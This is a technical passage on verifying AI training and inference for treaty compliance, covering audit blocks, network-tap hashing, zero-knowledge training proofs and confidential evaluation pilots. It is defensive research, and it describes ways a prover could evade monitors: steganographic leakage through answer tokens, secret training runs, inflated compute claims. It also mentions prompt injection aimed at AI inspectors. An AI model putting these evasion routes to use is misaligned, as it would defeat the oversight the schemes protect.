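Repeating a segment of a very large model's training takes a lot of computation and enough protected memory for the whole model. The fine-tuning audit in *Trusting What You Cannot See* avoids this by dividing the work into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few training steps. The provider hashes only the tensors, or arrays of numbers, at the edges of each block. These include the intermediate results passed forward and the corrections passed back between groups of layers. The provider also hashes the weights and the optimiser's state between groups of steps. The optimiser's state is the running information the training program uses to update the weights. A TEE can then repeat any block from the stored tensors without loading the rest of the model.

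One block's output is the next block's input, so a false result can't enter the chain unless at least one block fails when repeated, but there may be only one such block. *Trusting What You Cannot See* calculates that ten random checks have about a 65% chance of catching a provider who tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks. If the provider instead substituted weights from a secret run at a single point, only the blocks around that point would be false, and ten checks would probably miss them. A verifier would also need a test for sudden jumps in the weights, like the one Choi and colleagues used.

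For a model with 14 billion parameters and blocks of four layers by eight steps, the commitments made fine-tuning 19% slower. The provider had to store 214 GB for every 2,048 training examples, and checking a block took 58 seconds. At that rate, a million examples would require about 104 TB. The provider can save space by sending the hashes at the end of each stage, learning which blocks the client wants to check, and deleting the others. *SciCheck* does much the same, so the scientist never stores more than one pass through the data plus the segments already drawn. Deletion also leaves less for a thief to steal, but nobody can check the deleted records if a whistleblower comes forward a year later. A provider could store only the hashes and repeat the whole run when challenged, but this doubles the compute needed for training.

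*Training Witnesses* (2026) commits to every training step and replaces the full record with compact fingerprints, because a complete transcript would be too long to produce and check. Hashing tensors as they travel between chips could reduce the overhead further by shifting the work from the GPUs to the network equipment. Xia and colleagues recommend research on this but know of no published design for it.

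### An outside witness for the log

A commitment doesn't make a record true. A company could run a forbidden job, describe it as customers' requests, and commit to that description immediately. Even rerunning the supposed requests might not expose the lie, because the company could have copied them from another day or answered them on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier needs evidence from a source that the company can't rewrite. Shavit's snapshots come from the chip's firmware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gets its evidence from the network cables, building on Baker and colleagues' proposal for network taps.

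The monitoring device on each outside link hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover stores the traffic. When the verifier challenges a hash, the prover sends the original prompts and answers to a guarded facility, which reruns the model and checks whether it reproduces the hashed traffic. If enough random samples match, the cluster probably did the declared work and had little capacity left for anything else.

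The prover worries that the device could send the verifier more than hashes, so a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without any processor, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The verifier worries that the prover could smuggle results out in parts of a packet that software can fill freely, or in the length of the gaps between packets, so the device overwrites those parts with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Each side commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two numbers to generate the random values, so neither side controls the result. The verifier can watch through its own splitters. Each side still has to trust its own components, but the two sides don't need a processor that they both trust.

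The cost of storage appears manageable. A year's outgoing traffic from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would take up at most about 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to hold that much would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. This estimate assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper, so better packaging could greatly reduce the storage needed.

The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Because repeated runs can differ slightly, the facility has to tolerate small deviations, and a prover could use them to encode about 0.1 bits of secret data per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second could send out 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Taps at the edge of the cluster also can't detect work that stays inside it, so a secret experiment whose result is a single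 yes or no could easily escape notice. Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware, and the scheme fails if the building has any other connection to the outside world.

### What sealed records still reveal

Without salts, the verifier could recover simple records by hashing every possibility and comparing the results. If a weekly record gave one of 20 job types and a whole number of hours from 0 to 168, the verifier would have only 3,380 possibilities to hash. Each record needs its own secret salt because opening one record in a Merkle tree reveals its neighbour's hash. If the whole log shared a single salt, opening one record would reveal that salt and leave the others unprotected. A separate 256-bit salt for each record makes guessing infeasible.

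Network taps are harder to protect in this way because they hash traffic as it passes. If each hash covered only one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could identify the token by trying all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that in a month, one specialised chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens. It therefore recommends hashing at least ten tokens together, or grouping many packets. Adding salts to the traffic would be a poor solution because a prover could easily hide data in random-looking numbers.

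Even perfectly sealed commitments can reveal activity through their timing and number. If a company commits after every job, an observer can count its jobs. If it commits after every training step, the timing shows when it trains, much like the power records discussed earlier. With taps, the number of hashes per hour tracks customer demand. The length of a Merkle path also reveals the log's approximate size, since 20 hashes imply roughly half a million to a million records.

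Publishing one root at fixed times and padding the tree to a constant size with dummy records would hide most of this. The dummies need salts as well, or the verifier could recognise them. But if half the records are dummies, the verifier has to open about twice as many records to have the same chance of finding a false one.

Opened records are less confidential than sealed ones because someone has to examine their contents. A secure facility can limit who sees them, and a zero-knowledge proof might eventually make opening them unnecessary.

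### Honest records that fail the check

Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps four digits calculates 1,000 + 0.4 as 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,001. GPUs do billions of additions in an order that can vary with the hardware, the software and the other work in progress, so two correct runs of the same training may produce slightly different weights. Since even the smallest difference gives a completely different hash, the verifier can't check the weights by repeating the run and comparing hashes. It uses the hash to confirm that the stored weights are the ones the prover committed to, and then measures how far the weights from the repeated run are from them.

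The verifier therefore has to choose a tolerance loose enough for honest provers to pass but tight enough to catch cheaters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* measured rounding errors and the smallest changes an attacker would need. For inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the two were often about the same size, so no tolerance could reliably separate them. Using 32-bit numbers made the rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which was enough to separate them. Fine-tuning was safer even in bfloat16, because an attack on the weights required changes far larger than the rounding errors. A verifier could demand 32-bit inference, but it would be slower.

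Differences in software settings can cause much larger discrepancies. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) committed to each stage of a question-answering system built on a commercial language model. Two honest repetitions of one question gave very different results because the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. Alimoğlu fixed the prompt, but could not prevent the model's provider from changing the weights under the same name.

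One remedy is to record everything that affects the result. *OVIG* (2026) fixes the random seeds, the order of the data and the number formats before training starts, and publishes only Merkle roots of the data and checkpoints. Recent software can make inference bit-for-bit identical if the hardware, programs and grouping of requests are the same. But to repeat the work this precisely, the verifier's facility needs details of how the developer groups requests and splits a model among chips, which are among the details developers most want to protect.

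Opening more records produces more false alarms. If 0.1% of honest records fail by accident, 300 challenges have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. With 30,000 challenges, the verifier should expect about 30 accidental failures, and three deliberately falsified records would be hard to spot among them. The verifier should therefore check further before making an accusation based on a single failure. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating a suspicious segment several times to see whether the reported result falls well outside the normal variation.

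Missing records are harder to judge, because a prover can lose data through a broken disk or delete it to avoid being caught. Shavit treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Excusing every loss would make the scheme useless, since a cheater could wait for the draw and then claim to have lost any false records that were selected. But if a company with a million records accidentally loses 0.5% of them, 300 challenges have a 78% chance of hitting at least one missing record. Keeping several copies, perhaps including one with an outside party, would reduce the losses. The rules could also require the prover to declare lost records before each draw and limit how many it may declare. A cheater could still hide work among the declared losses, so the limit has to be too low to hide a forbidden training run.

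## Examining opened records without letting the examiner keep them

When a prover opens a challenged record, matching hashes show only that nobody has changed it. Someone still has to read the record to tell whether it is true and whether the rules allowed the work it describes. Random sampling limits this reading to a small share of the log, but it does little to protect the model. The examiner needs the complete weights to rerun even one customer's request, so a single challenge can expose the developer's most valuable file. For Meta's largest Llama model, the weights take up about 810 GB in 16-bit numbers.

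### What may enter and what may leave

A secure examination environment is a guarded computer or cluster that takes in secret records and releases only a very small, agreed result. Each opening needs its own rule.

| Part | What may pass | Who controls or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's way in | The list of challenged records | The prover watches for signals going the other way |
| Prover's way in | The records, with the weights and settings for rerunning the work | The verifier compares the records with earlier commitments |
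| Checking program | Code that both sides have approved | Both sides sign it before it runs |
| Way out | A verdict of fixed length at a fixed time | Both sides receive identical copies |
| Walls and power lines | Nothing that carries information | Guards and sensors from both sides |

A well-defended data centre meets only part of this description. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that protect AI models from hostile states with strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND considers the technology ready to use. But those sites protect an owner from outsiders, while an examination environment must also contain a machine or program that the owner's rival relies on.

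Protected chips alone don't stop an examiner from keeping the records either. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a trusted execution environment does not by itself stop the software inside it from sending data over the network or writing it to a disk. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) instead proposes a whole data centre that both sides have verified. Together with monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, such a facility could make rules on large-scale AI verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

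### Whose computer and whose walls

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes three ways to examine a record. Like the network taps described earlier, a device belonging to the verifier commits to all the traffic from the prover's chips. When the verifier challenges an output, the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well. The prover can hide information only in what the computation can't predict. For example, if the computation leaves two equally likely next tokens, the choice between them can hide one bit of a secret result.

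The prover's computer can run inside the verifier's enclosure, whose walls keep it from receiving outside help, such as a copy of the answer it is supposed to calculate. The verifier could hide antennas or power sensors in those walls to steal information, and the prover could bring a computer that returns stored answers instead of calculating them. Sealing the computer in before the challenge is randomly drawn makes the prover's deception much harder, because the computer would have to store the answers to every possible challenge.

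**The verifier's computer inside the prover's enclosure.** The verifier can trust the calculation because it supplies the computer, but that computer reads all the prover's secrets. It could leak them by radio, through the power line or in the wording of its verdict, and the prover's enclosure has to block these leaks. The verifier can never take the machine back, since its memory may still hold the model weights. The prover could deceive the verifier by tampering with the machine, which sits in the prover's own building, or by replacing the verdict on its way out. A digital signature would expose a replaced verdict, but preventing tampering takes guards and inspections.

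With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier's machines never handle the secrets, so the verifier could learn only what the statement and its public details reveal. Those details can matter because standard proof systems for AI hide a model's weights but require its architecture to be public, as Cankaya notes. The prover could deceive the verifier only by exploiting a flaw in the proof system or its software. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs.

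For a treaty between rivals, putting the verifier's computer inside the prover's enclosure looks like the best of the three options until proofs require less computation. The prover, which has the most to lose from a leak, controls what leaves the enclosure, while the verifier controls the calculation whose result it needs to trust.

A prover can report a correct result but overstate how much compute it took. Baker and colleagues call this an inflated compute use attack. A prover might declare a wasteful program that needs 1,000 chip-hours, run an efficient one that needs 600, and use the other 400 in secret. Both programs give the same output, so rerunning the declared one wouldn't expose the lie. Cankaya suggests simulating what the prover's hardware could have produced in the time and comparing that with what it did produce.

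### From a captured request to a released verdict

Cankaya's system places the verifier's computers inside the prover's data centre, next to one set of computers that the prover trusts and another that a third party trusts. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. A customer's request to a chatbot would pass through the system as follows.

1. Network taps commit to the request and the answer, as described earlier. The prover also keeps a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes contains.
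2. Later, perhaps much later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into the examination environment over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser.
3. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and everything that affects the arithmetic. This includes the weights, the type of chip, the software versions, the way the prover split the model among chips, and the number of requests it processed together.
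4. Each of the three sets of computers separately checks the hashes, reassembles the request and repeats the computation.
5. Each then screens the work against the rules. It might check that the model was on the approved list and that the answer didn't help with a banned activity.
6. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
7. The prover's equipment converts the outgoing light signal to electricity and back, which strips out anything hidden in the light itself, and sends it on at a time that reveals nothing. Optical splitters give both sides a copy. If all is well, the message might contain only the challenged hashes. Otherwise it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

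The three sets of computers might fill only three server racks. They are air-gapped, with no connection to the outside world except the controlled links, and both sides monitor them physically. Each set also needs different suppliers, hardware and software, because a flaw common to all three would let an attacker corrupt every verdict in the same way.

AI chips are too complicated for even their owners to secure fully, so Cankaya pairs them with a small, simple device that manages their work. The device gives the chips a computation's inputs but withholds the result the prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

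The duplicate checks work only if different machines get exactly the same result, but rounding differences make repeated AI computations diverge. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that an examiner can reproduce an output exactly, without slowing the original work, if the prover records the right details and avoids calculations whose order depends on which chip process finishes first. Cankaya has emulated the rounding of a model with 4 billion parameters this way, but has not yet optimised the emulator for speed, so it is unclear how much computing time a frontier model would need.

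Any one party can also block a verdict, which is a more awkward problem. If a prover's violation is about to come to light, its own computers could report a different result, turning a proven violation into a technical dispute. Cankaya's draft proposes that every disagreement trigger an investigation, but leaves the form of that investigation to later work. It would have to be unpleasant enough that a guilty prover would gain nothing by forcing one.

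#### Keeping even encrypted data on site

According to Cankaya's summary of the system, confidential data must never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. A rival could keep an encrypted copy and read it once someone steals the key or breaks the cipher. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, had instead assumed that the plaintext would go to a separate secure cluster that the verifier trusts.

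The stricter rule requires a separate examination environment at every monitored data centre, and each one is another place where the verifier's machines could leak secrets. Cankaya would accept a slow hidden channel out of the prover's ordinary servers, because a few hundred bits per second are too little to run a useful secret AI service. In an examination environment, even a handful of bits could do damage, because the verifier's machine can read everything and choose which bits to send. Later in the draft, Cankaya mentions using fewer, shared environments instead and asks which arrangement governments would consider secure enough, so the on-site rule is a preference that remains open to revision. The draft also leaves open how to install and power the machines without creating a new way for data to get out.

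### How much a yes or no gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A series of k such answers carries at most k bits, which is enough to pick out one of 2ᵏ possibilities.

If the verifier could write its own yes-or-no questions, it could use the repeated halving that narrows down a compute total to learn other secrets too. Eight answers would reveal a model's number of layers if it was between 1 and 256. The verifier could read a 256-bit encryption key in 256 questions by asking whether each bit was a 1. An audit that released a separate verdict on each of 300 records would therefore give out enough answers to reveal the whole key.

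Agreeing the questions in advance lets the prover reject any that concern something other than compliance. Writing them down early isn't enough on its own, because 256 questions about the digits of a key reveal just as much if the verifier submits them all at once. The number of possible answers also has to be small. If the environment reports every week for a year whether a training run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, it gives 52 answers. Freely chosen questions could reveal 52 bits. But the answer to this question can change from no to yes only once, so there are just 53 possible series of answers, and the verifier can learn at most

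log₂ 53 ≈ 5.7 bits

A single yes-or-no answer at the end of the year would reveal at most one bit. Combining the verdicts on 300 records into one answer about whether they all passed would also reveal at most one bit, but after a failure the verifier would know less about where to look.

Anything else that varies can carry information too. Cankaya cites a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Each answer can carry two bits. If it could be sent at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing could carry about ten more.

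A malicious machine can also give a wrong result on purpose, so that the comparison fails and no verdict appears. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate. The limit would have to be very low, because the verifier can also encode information in the timing of the faults. With daily reports and up to ten faults a year, the choice of days could carry about 63 bits.

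Hiding the computation doesn't prevent this kind of leak. *VeriRouter* (2026) describes a way to prove that an AI service follows a secret policy when choosing which model answers each request. Someone may still be able to infer the policy by sending many requests, each based on the previous answer.

The verifier has good reasons to resist a fixed list of tests. Shavit's design keeps some tests secret so that a forger can't prepare for them. Cankaya wants to re-examine old records with newer software, which would force a cheater to anticipate tests that don't exist yet. Requiring both sides to sign every new program would protect the prover but let it veto tests it expected to fail. A treaty might do better to allow new tests from an agreed category and limit each audit to one combined verdict. The verifier could still misuse a test to steal one bit of information, but doing so would use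 up an entire audit.

### What the confidential evaluation pilots tested

Institutions have tried a simpler form of secure examination to test AI models. The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software that lets an outsider run an approved computation on data they can't see. In the basic procedure that *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes, a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

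In 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, to see whether two organisations could do this together. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that each organisation kept its material on its own servers and provided a made-up substitute in the same format. A researcher used the substitutes to write the test. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and sent the real material over encrypted links to a protected environment on an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The researcher who had started the test received the results, and the protected environment shut down.

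The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Getting the people to agree took most of the time, which matters for any scheme that requires the prover to approve each question.

The pilot put no real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Everyone could see the model's architecture. The pilot also didn't involve a large cluster, where the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model.

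A second round in 2026 used real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. One evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this kind of test as the central goal that the 2024 pilot had not reached.

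*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that its evaluation still required some trust in Google. The plan was to let each side hide sensitive parts of its code, provided those parts called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Rewriting Google's software to fit proved too difficult, so some of it ran without inspection, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild parts of the system software to confirm that they matched the published source. Google owned the model and the cloud, and it also signed and verified the attestation, so the attestation would give little reassurance to an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating.

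The pilots are good evidence that two cooperative organisations can keep secrets from each other during a test, but much weaker evidence that the approach would work for treaty verification, where the prover may be a hostile state with physical access to the chips. In the 2026 pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, so the environment released far more than a verdict. Testing a model on new prompts also doesn't show what a data centre computed last month. Showing that would require records and commitments from that time. Finally, the 2026 pilot used one H100, while a large training run needs the cluster-wide protection that Ansari lists as missing.

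### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Arms inspectors have faced a similar dilemma for decades. To verify that a country is dismantling a real nuclear warhead, they need to measure it, but detailed measurements would reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it out of sight and shows only a pass or a fail. Cankaya describes two American designs, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses radiation detector readings with jointly developed software, which runs on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

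According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival parties can both trust, and have not managed anything beyond extremely simple custom chips. Cankaya's system therefore gives each side its own computers and limits the shared parts to optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which inspectors can examine for hidden logic.

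In 2014, another group, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposed removing the electronics altogether. Their physical zero-knowledge test compares a warhead with a reference warhead known to be real. The inspector sends neutrons through each object onto a grid of detectors, which the owner has secretly preloaded with the negative of the expected image. For example, if a genuine warhead should add 300 counts at one spot, the owner preloads 700. A genuine warhead then brings every spot to about 1,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture, while a fake leaves a visible pattern.

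The owner could cheat by preparing one set of detectors to match a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. Half the time, the doctored set ends up behind the reference warhead and exposes the fraud, so a cheater would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping detection over ten rounds. In 2016, Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the comparison using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. Neutrons created tiny bubbles in the detectors, so no electronics had to handle the secret image.

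The method needs a reference object, so it has no direct equivalent for most AI rules. The closest case is a rule that permits only approved models, since an examiner can compare the model in use with the approved copy. A new training run has no such reference. To decide whether it broke a rule, the examiner may have to interpret code, data and conversations, which takes programmable computers and perhaps an AI inspector. Cankaya warns that AI inspectors need to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the records telling the AI to approve them. Another difference is that neutrons pass through the warhead itself, whereas an AI log is the prover's own description, so the examiner still needs taps or other physical evidence.

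The consequences of a leak differ too. A stolen warhead image might help a country design a weapon, but the country would still have to obtain the nuclear material and build the weapon. Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights the same day. Inspectors would also examine a given warhead only a few times, whereas Cankaya expects millions of workloads a day to be screened under an AI treaty. At that rate, an environment that leaked one bit per thousand workloads could give away a 256-bit key in a few hours.

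## What it costs to prove neural network training in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof would make the guarded room unnecessary, because the prover does all the computation on its own machines and sends the verifier only a file, often a few megabytes in size. Producing that file for a training run still takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as the training itself.

### Turning training into equations

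Proof systems do arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime, so a total that reaches the prime wraps around to zero. Neural networks use fractions, so the prover multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds it, a step that *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) calls quantisation. At a scale of 1,000, 0.731 becomes 731 and 0.2 becomes 200. Their product, 146,200, is at a scale of a million, so the prover divides it by 1,000 and rounds to get 146.

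The prover then writes the computation as a list of equations between these numbers. It also commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate results, using a scheme that, unlike a hash, lets it later prove the value of a weighted sum of all the numbers in a matrix without revealing any one of them. The verifier chooses the coefficients of each sum at random after the prover has committed.

### A matrix product checked by hand

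Suppose a prover claims that multiplying A by B gives C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

To avoid repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks two random numbers, say u = 3 and v = 5. It combines the rows with weights 1 − u = −2 and u = 3, and the columns with weights 1 − v = −4 and v = 5.

Rows of A: −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (7, 8)

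Columns of B: −4 × (5, 7) + 5 × (6, 8) = (10, 12)

Blending C both ways gives 166. If C is correct, this has to equal 7 × 10 + 8 × 12, and it does.

In a real model that last sum would have thousands of terms. A method called sumcheck shortens it. The prover draws a straight line through 7 and 8, which is 7 + w, and another through 10 and 12, which is 10 + 2w. It sends the verifier their product:

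g(w) = (7 + w)(10 + 2w) = 70 + 24w + 2w²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, then picks another random number, say w = 4, and calculates g(4) = 198. It then has only one multiplication left to check, 11 × 18 = 198. The 11 and the 18 are blends of the entries of A and B, so the prover can prove their values from its commitments.

If the prover lies and says the last entry of C is 51, the blend of C becomes 181, so the prover needs a false g whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 181, such as 70 + 24w + 17w². At w = 4 this gives 438, but the commitments still give 198. Two different quadratic curves can meet at no more than two points, so the lie goes undetected only if the verifier picks one of those points. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws the random numbers from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so this risk is negligible.

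Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum over the 16,384 columns of one of Meta's matrices would take 14 rounds. Two refinements make the method usable. The plain version reveals a little about A and B (here, the 11 and the 18), so the prover commits to these values without revealing them and proves only that they are consistent with each other. The prover can also derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, instead of waiting for the verifier to send them, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

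### Lookup tables and folded proofs

Some steps in a neural network, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, aren't made of additions and multiplications. For these, the two sides agree on a public table of permitted inputs and their outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. Suppose the table's entries, each coded as one number, are 1, 4 and 9, and the prover used 4, 4 and 9. For a random number β, the prover shows that

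1/(β+4) + 1/(β+4) + 1/(β+9) = 2/(β+4) + 1/(β+9)

where the left side comes from the secret values and the right side from the table, with a count for each entry. If the prover had used a 5, the term 1/(β+5) would have nothing to match it. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 entries. Softmax needs finer inputs than one such table can hold, so they cut each input into five pieces, look up the exponential of each piece and multiply the results.

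Training repeats the same operations at every layer and step, so *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) stacks matching operations and proves each stack as a single larger operation. For a network of 10 million parameters, stacking the layers within a step cut the proving time per step from 49 seconds to about 6, and also stacking 16 steps together cut it to 0.84 seconds. Larger stacks brought no further gain because the GPU ran out of memory.

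Another approach is to prove each training step separately and then fold the proofs together. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes hashes of the weights before and after each step in that step's proof, so that the end of one step has to match the start of the next. The prover then combines the proofs in pairs, with each new proof certifying that two earlier ones are valid, until only one is left. Folding 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and a laptop could check the final proof in about 0.18 seconds. Folding reduces the verifier's work, but the prover still has to produce all 10,000 proofs first.

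### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Inference needs only a forward pass, but a proof of training must also account for every intermediate result of the backward pass. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

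The optimiser then changes the weights. AdamW, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other, which requires more table lookups. A provider can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment for every inference request, but full training changes every weight at every step. Researchers working on language models have therefore mostly built proofs for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside them.

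A long training run also has perhaps a million steps, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. The training has to happen in order, but once the prover has recorded and committed to every step, different chips can prove different steps at the same time.

Rounding is a more serious problem. At zkDL's scale of 2¹⁶, the smallest positive number it can represent is about 0.000015, and a training step often changes a weight by less than that. Akgül and colleagues used 14 binary digits after the point and suggest that larger models may need 20 for AdamW to stay stable. With their settings, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2% to 3% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

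The more important consequence for a verifier is that the proof covers whole-number arithmetic, while the developer's chips normally use floating point. If a developer trains as usual and then recalculates everything in whole numbers, the proof covers only the recalculation. To prove what the chips originally did, the developer would have to train in a proof-friendly format from the start or accept a tolerance between the two calculations. Setting that tolerance raises the same problem as it does when a verifier repeats sampled work.

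### What researchers have measured

Early systems handled very small models. VeriML, for example, took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation on a small image network that took 1.5 seconds to run, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The proof took only about 11 times as long as the computation, but Liao and colleagues class VeriML among the methods that check only snapshots of training.

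Garg and colleagues (2023) proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 262,144 records. For this work, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives a time of 72 seconds for one training pass including the proof, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives 600 seconds for the proof and another 3,690 seconds for the commitments. The two papers may describe different amounts of training.

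Kaizen (2024) proved complete neural network training steps, including the backward pass, on a simplified version of the image network VGG-11. Liang and colleagues report that each proof took 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, for a batch of 16 images. An auditor who was allowed to see the data could check the training much faster by repeating it. The method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training* took 6 seconds to train and audit the same step.

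| System | What one proof covers | Model size | Hardware | Prover time | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression | About 1,000 parameters | – | 72 s or 600 s (see above) | 30 s |
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | – | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s |
| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | One full step, in a group of 16 or more | 10 million | One A100 | 0.84 s | 0.2–0.8 s |
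| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | One LoRA step on one text sample | 3–13 billion | One A100 | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
| zkLoRA, measured by Xia and colleagues | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 7 and 13 billion | One A100 | 253 s and 327 s | 40 s and 47 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | Not reported | 2–4 GPUs | 17–31 s | 0.18 s for the folded proof |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 and 13 billion | One A100 | 41–59 s and 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

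The rows aren't directly comparable because each system proves a different statement. Kaizen and zkDL both handled about 10 million parameters, but Kaizen's network was convolutional, while zkDL's had only fully connected layers, which suit stacking.

The zkLoRA results, which later appeared under the name VeriLoRA, are the best documented for language models, because the code is public and Xia and colleagues have timed it again. Their test wasn't independent, since Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, and one of their measurements is implausible. They report that proving a step on the 7-billion-parameter model took 253 seconds, 11,100 times as long as the ordinary step, which implies an ordinary step of 23 milliseconds. But the forward pass alone takes about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations for 2,048 tokens, which would take an A100 92 milliseconds at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second.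 The ordinary step must therefore have covered only part of the model, perhaps one of its 32 layers. If it covered one layer and the proof covered the whole model, the real overhead is closer to 350 times (11,100 ÷ 32). If the proof also covered only one layer, 11,100 is right for that layer, but proving the whole model would take about 32 times as long as the reported 253 seconds.

The figures from Akgül and colleagues also need confirming. Their default batch is 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Proving a batch of that size in 17 seconds would be nearly a thousand times faster per token than the re-measured zkLoRA, on at most four times as many GPUs. A small base model could explain much of the gap, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported.

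### What the verifier still learns

These proofs hide the weights and the data but reveal much about how the model was trained. In zkDL, both sides agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of training steps, the optimiser and the learning rates. Akgül and colleagues also make the optimiser's settings, the schedule and the limits on batches public. A verifier could calculate the parameter count and the number of training tokens from these details, much as it could from an operation trace. The developer could have the proof checked inside a secure examination environment. A small computer would be enough for this, and it would never hold the weights.

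The proof also doesn't verify the developer's description of its data. Akgül and colleagues can prove that no more than 5% of the training examples carried a "medical" label, but a developer could label medical records as something else. A valid proof doesn't rule out a separate training run on other chips either.

The verifier has to trust the proof software, though not a chip maker. While testing a reworked public version of zkLLM, a system for proving inference, Xia and colleagues found that it accepted proofs even after someone changed the values of the weights. The mathematics was sound, but the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. Before relying on such a system in a treaty, each side would want to write its own checking program and try to break the other's.

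### Proving how a finished model scores

In zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by not proving the training itself. An auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test text, then runs the model on that text and proves its score.

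Proving this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each figure is the sum of separate timings for the main operations, run on made-up numbers with the right dimensions and a single sequence of 512 tokens, so a complete proof could take longer. For the smaller models, committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse that commitment in later audits. Softmax accounts for more than half of the proving time.

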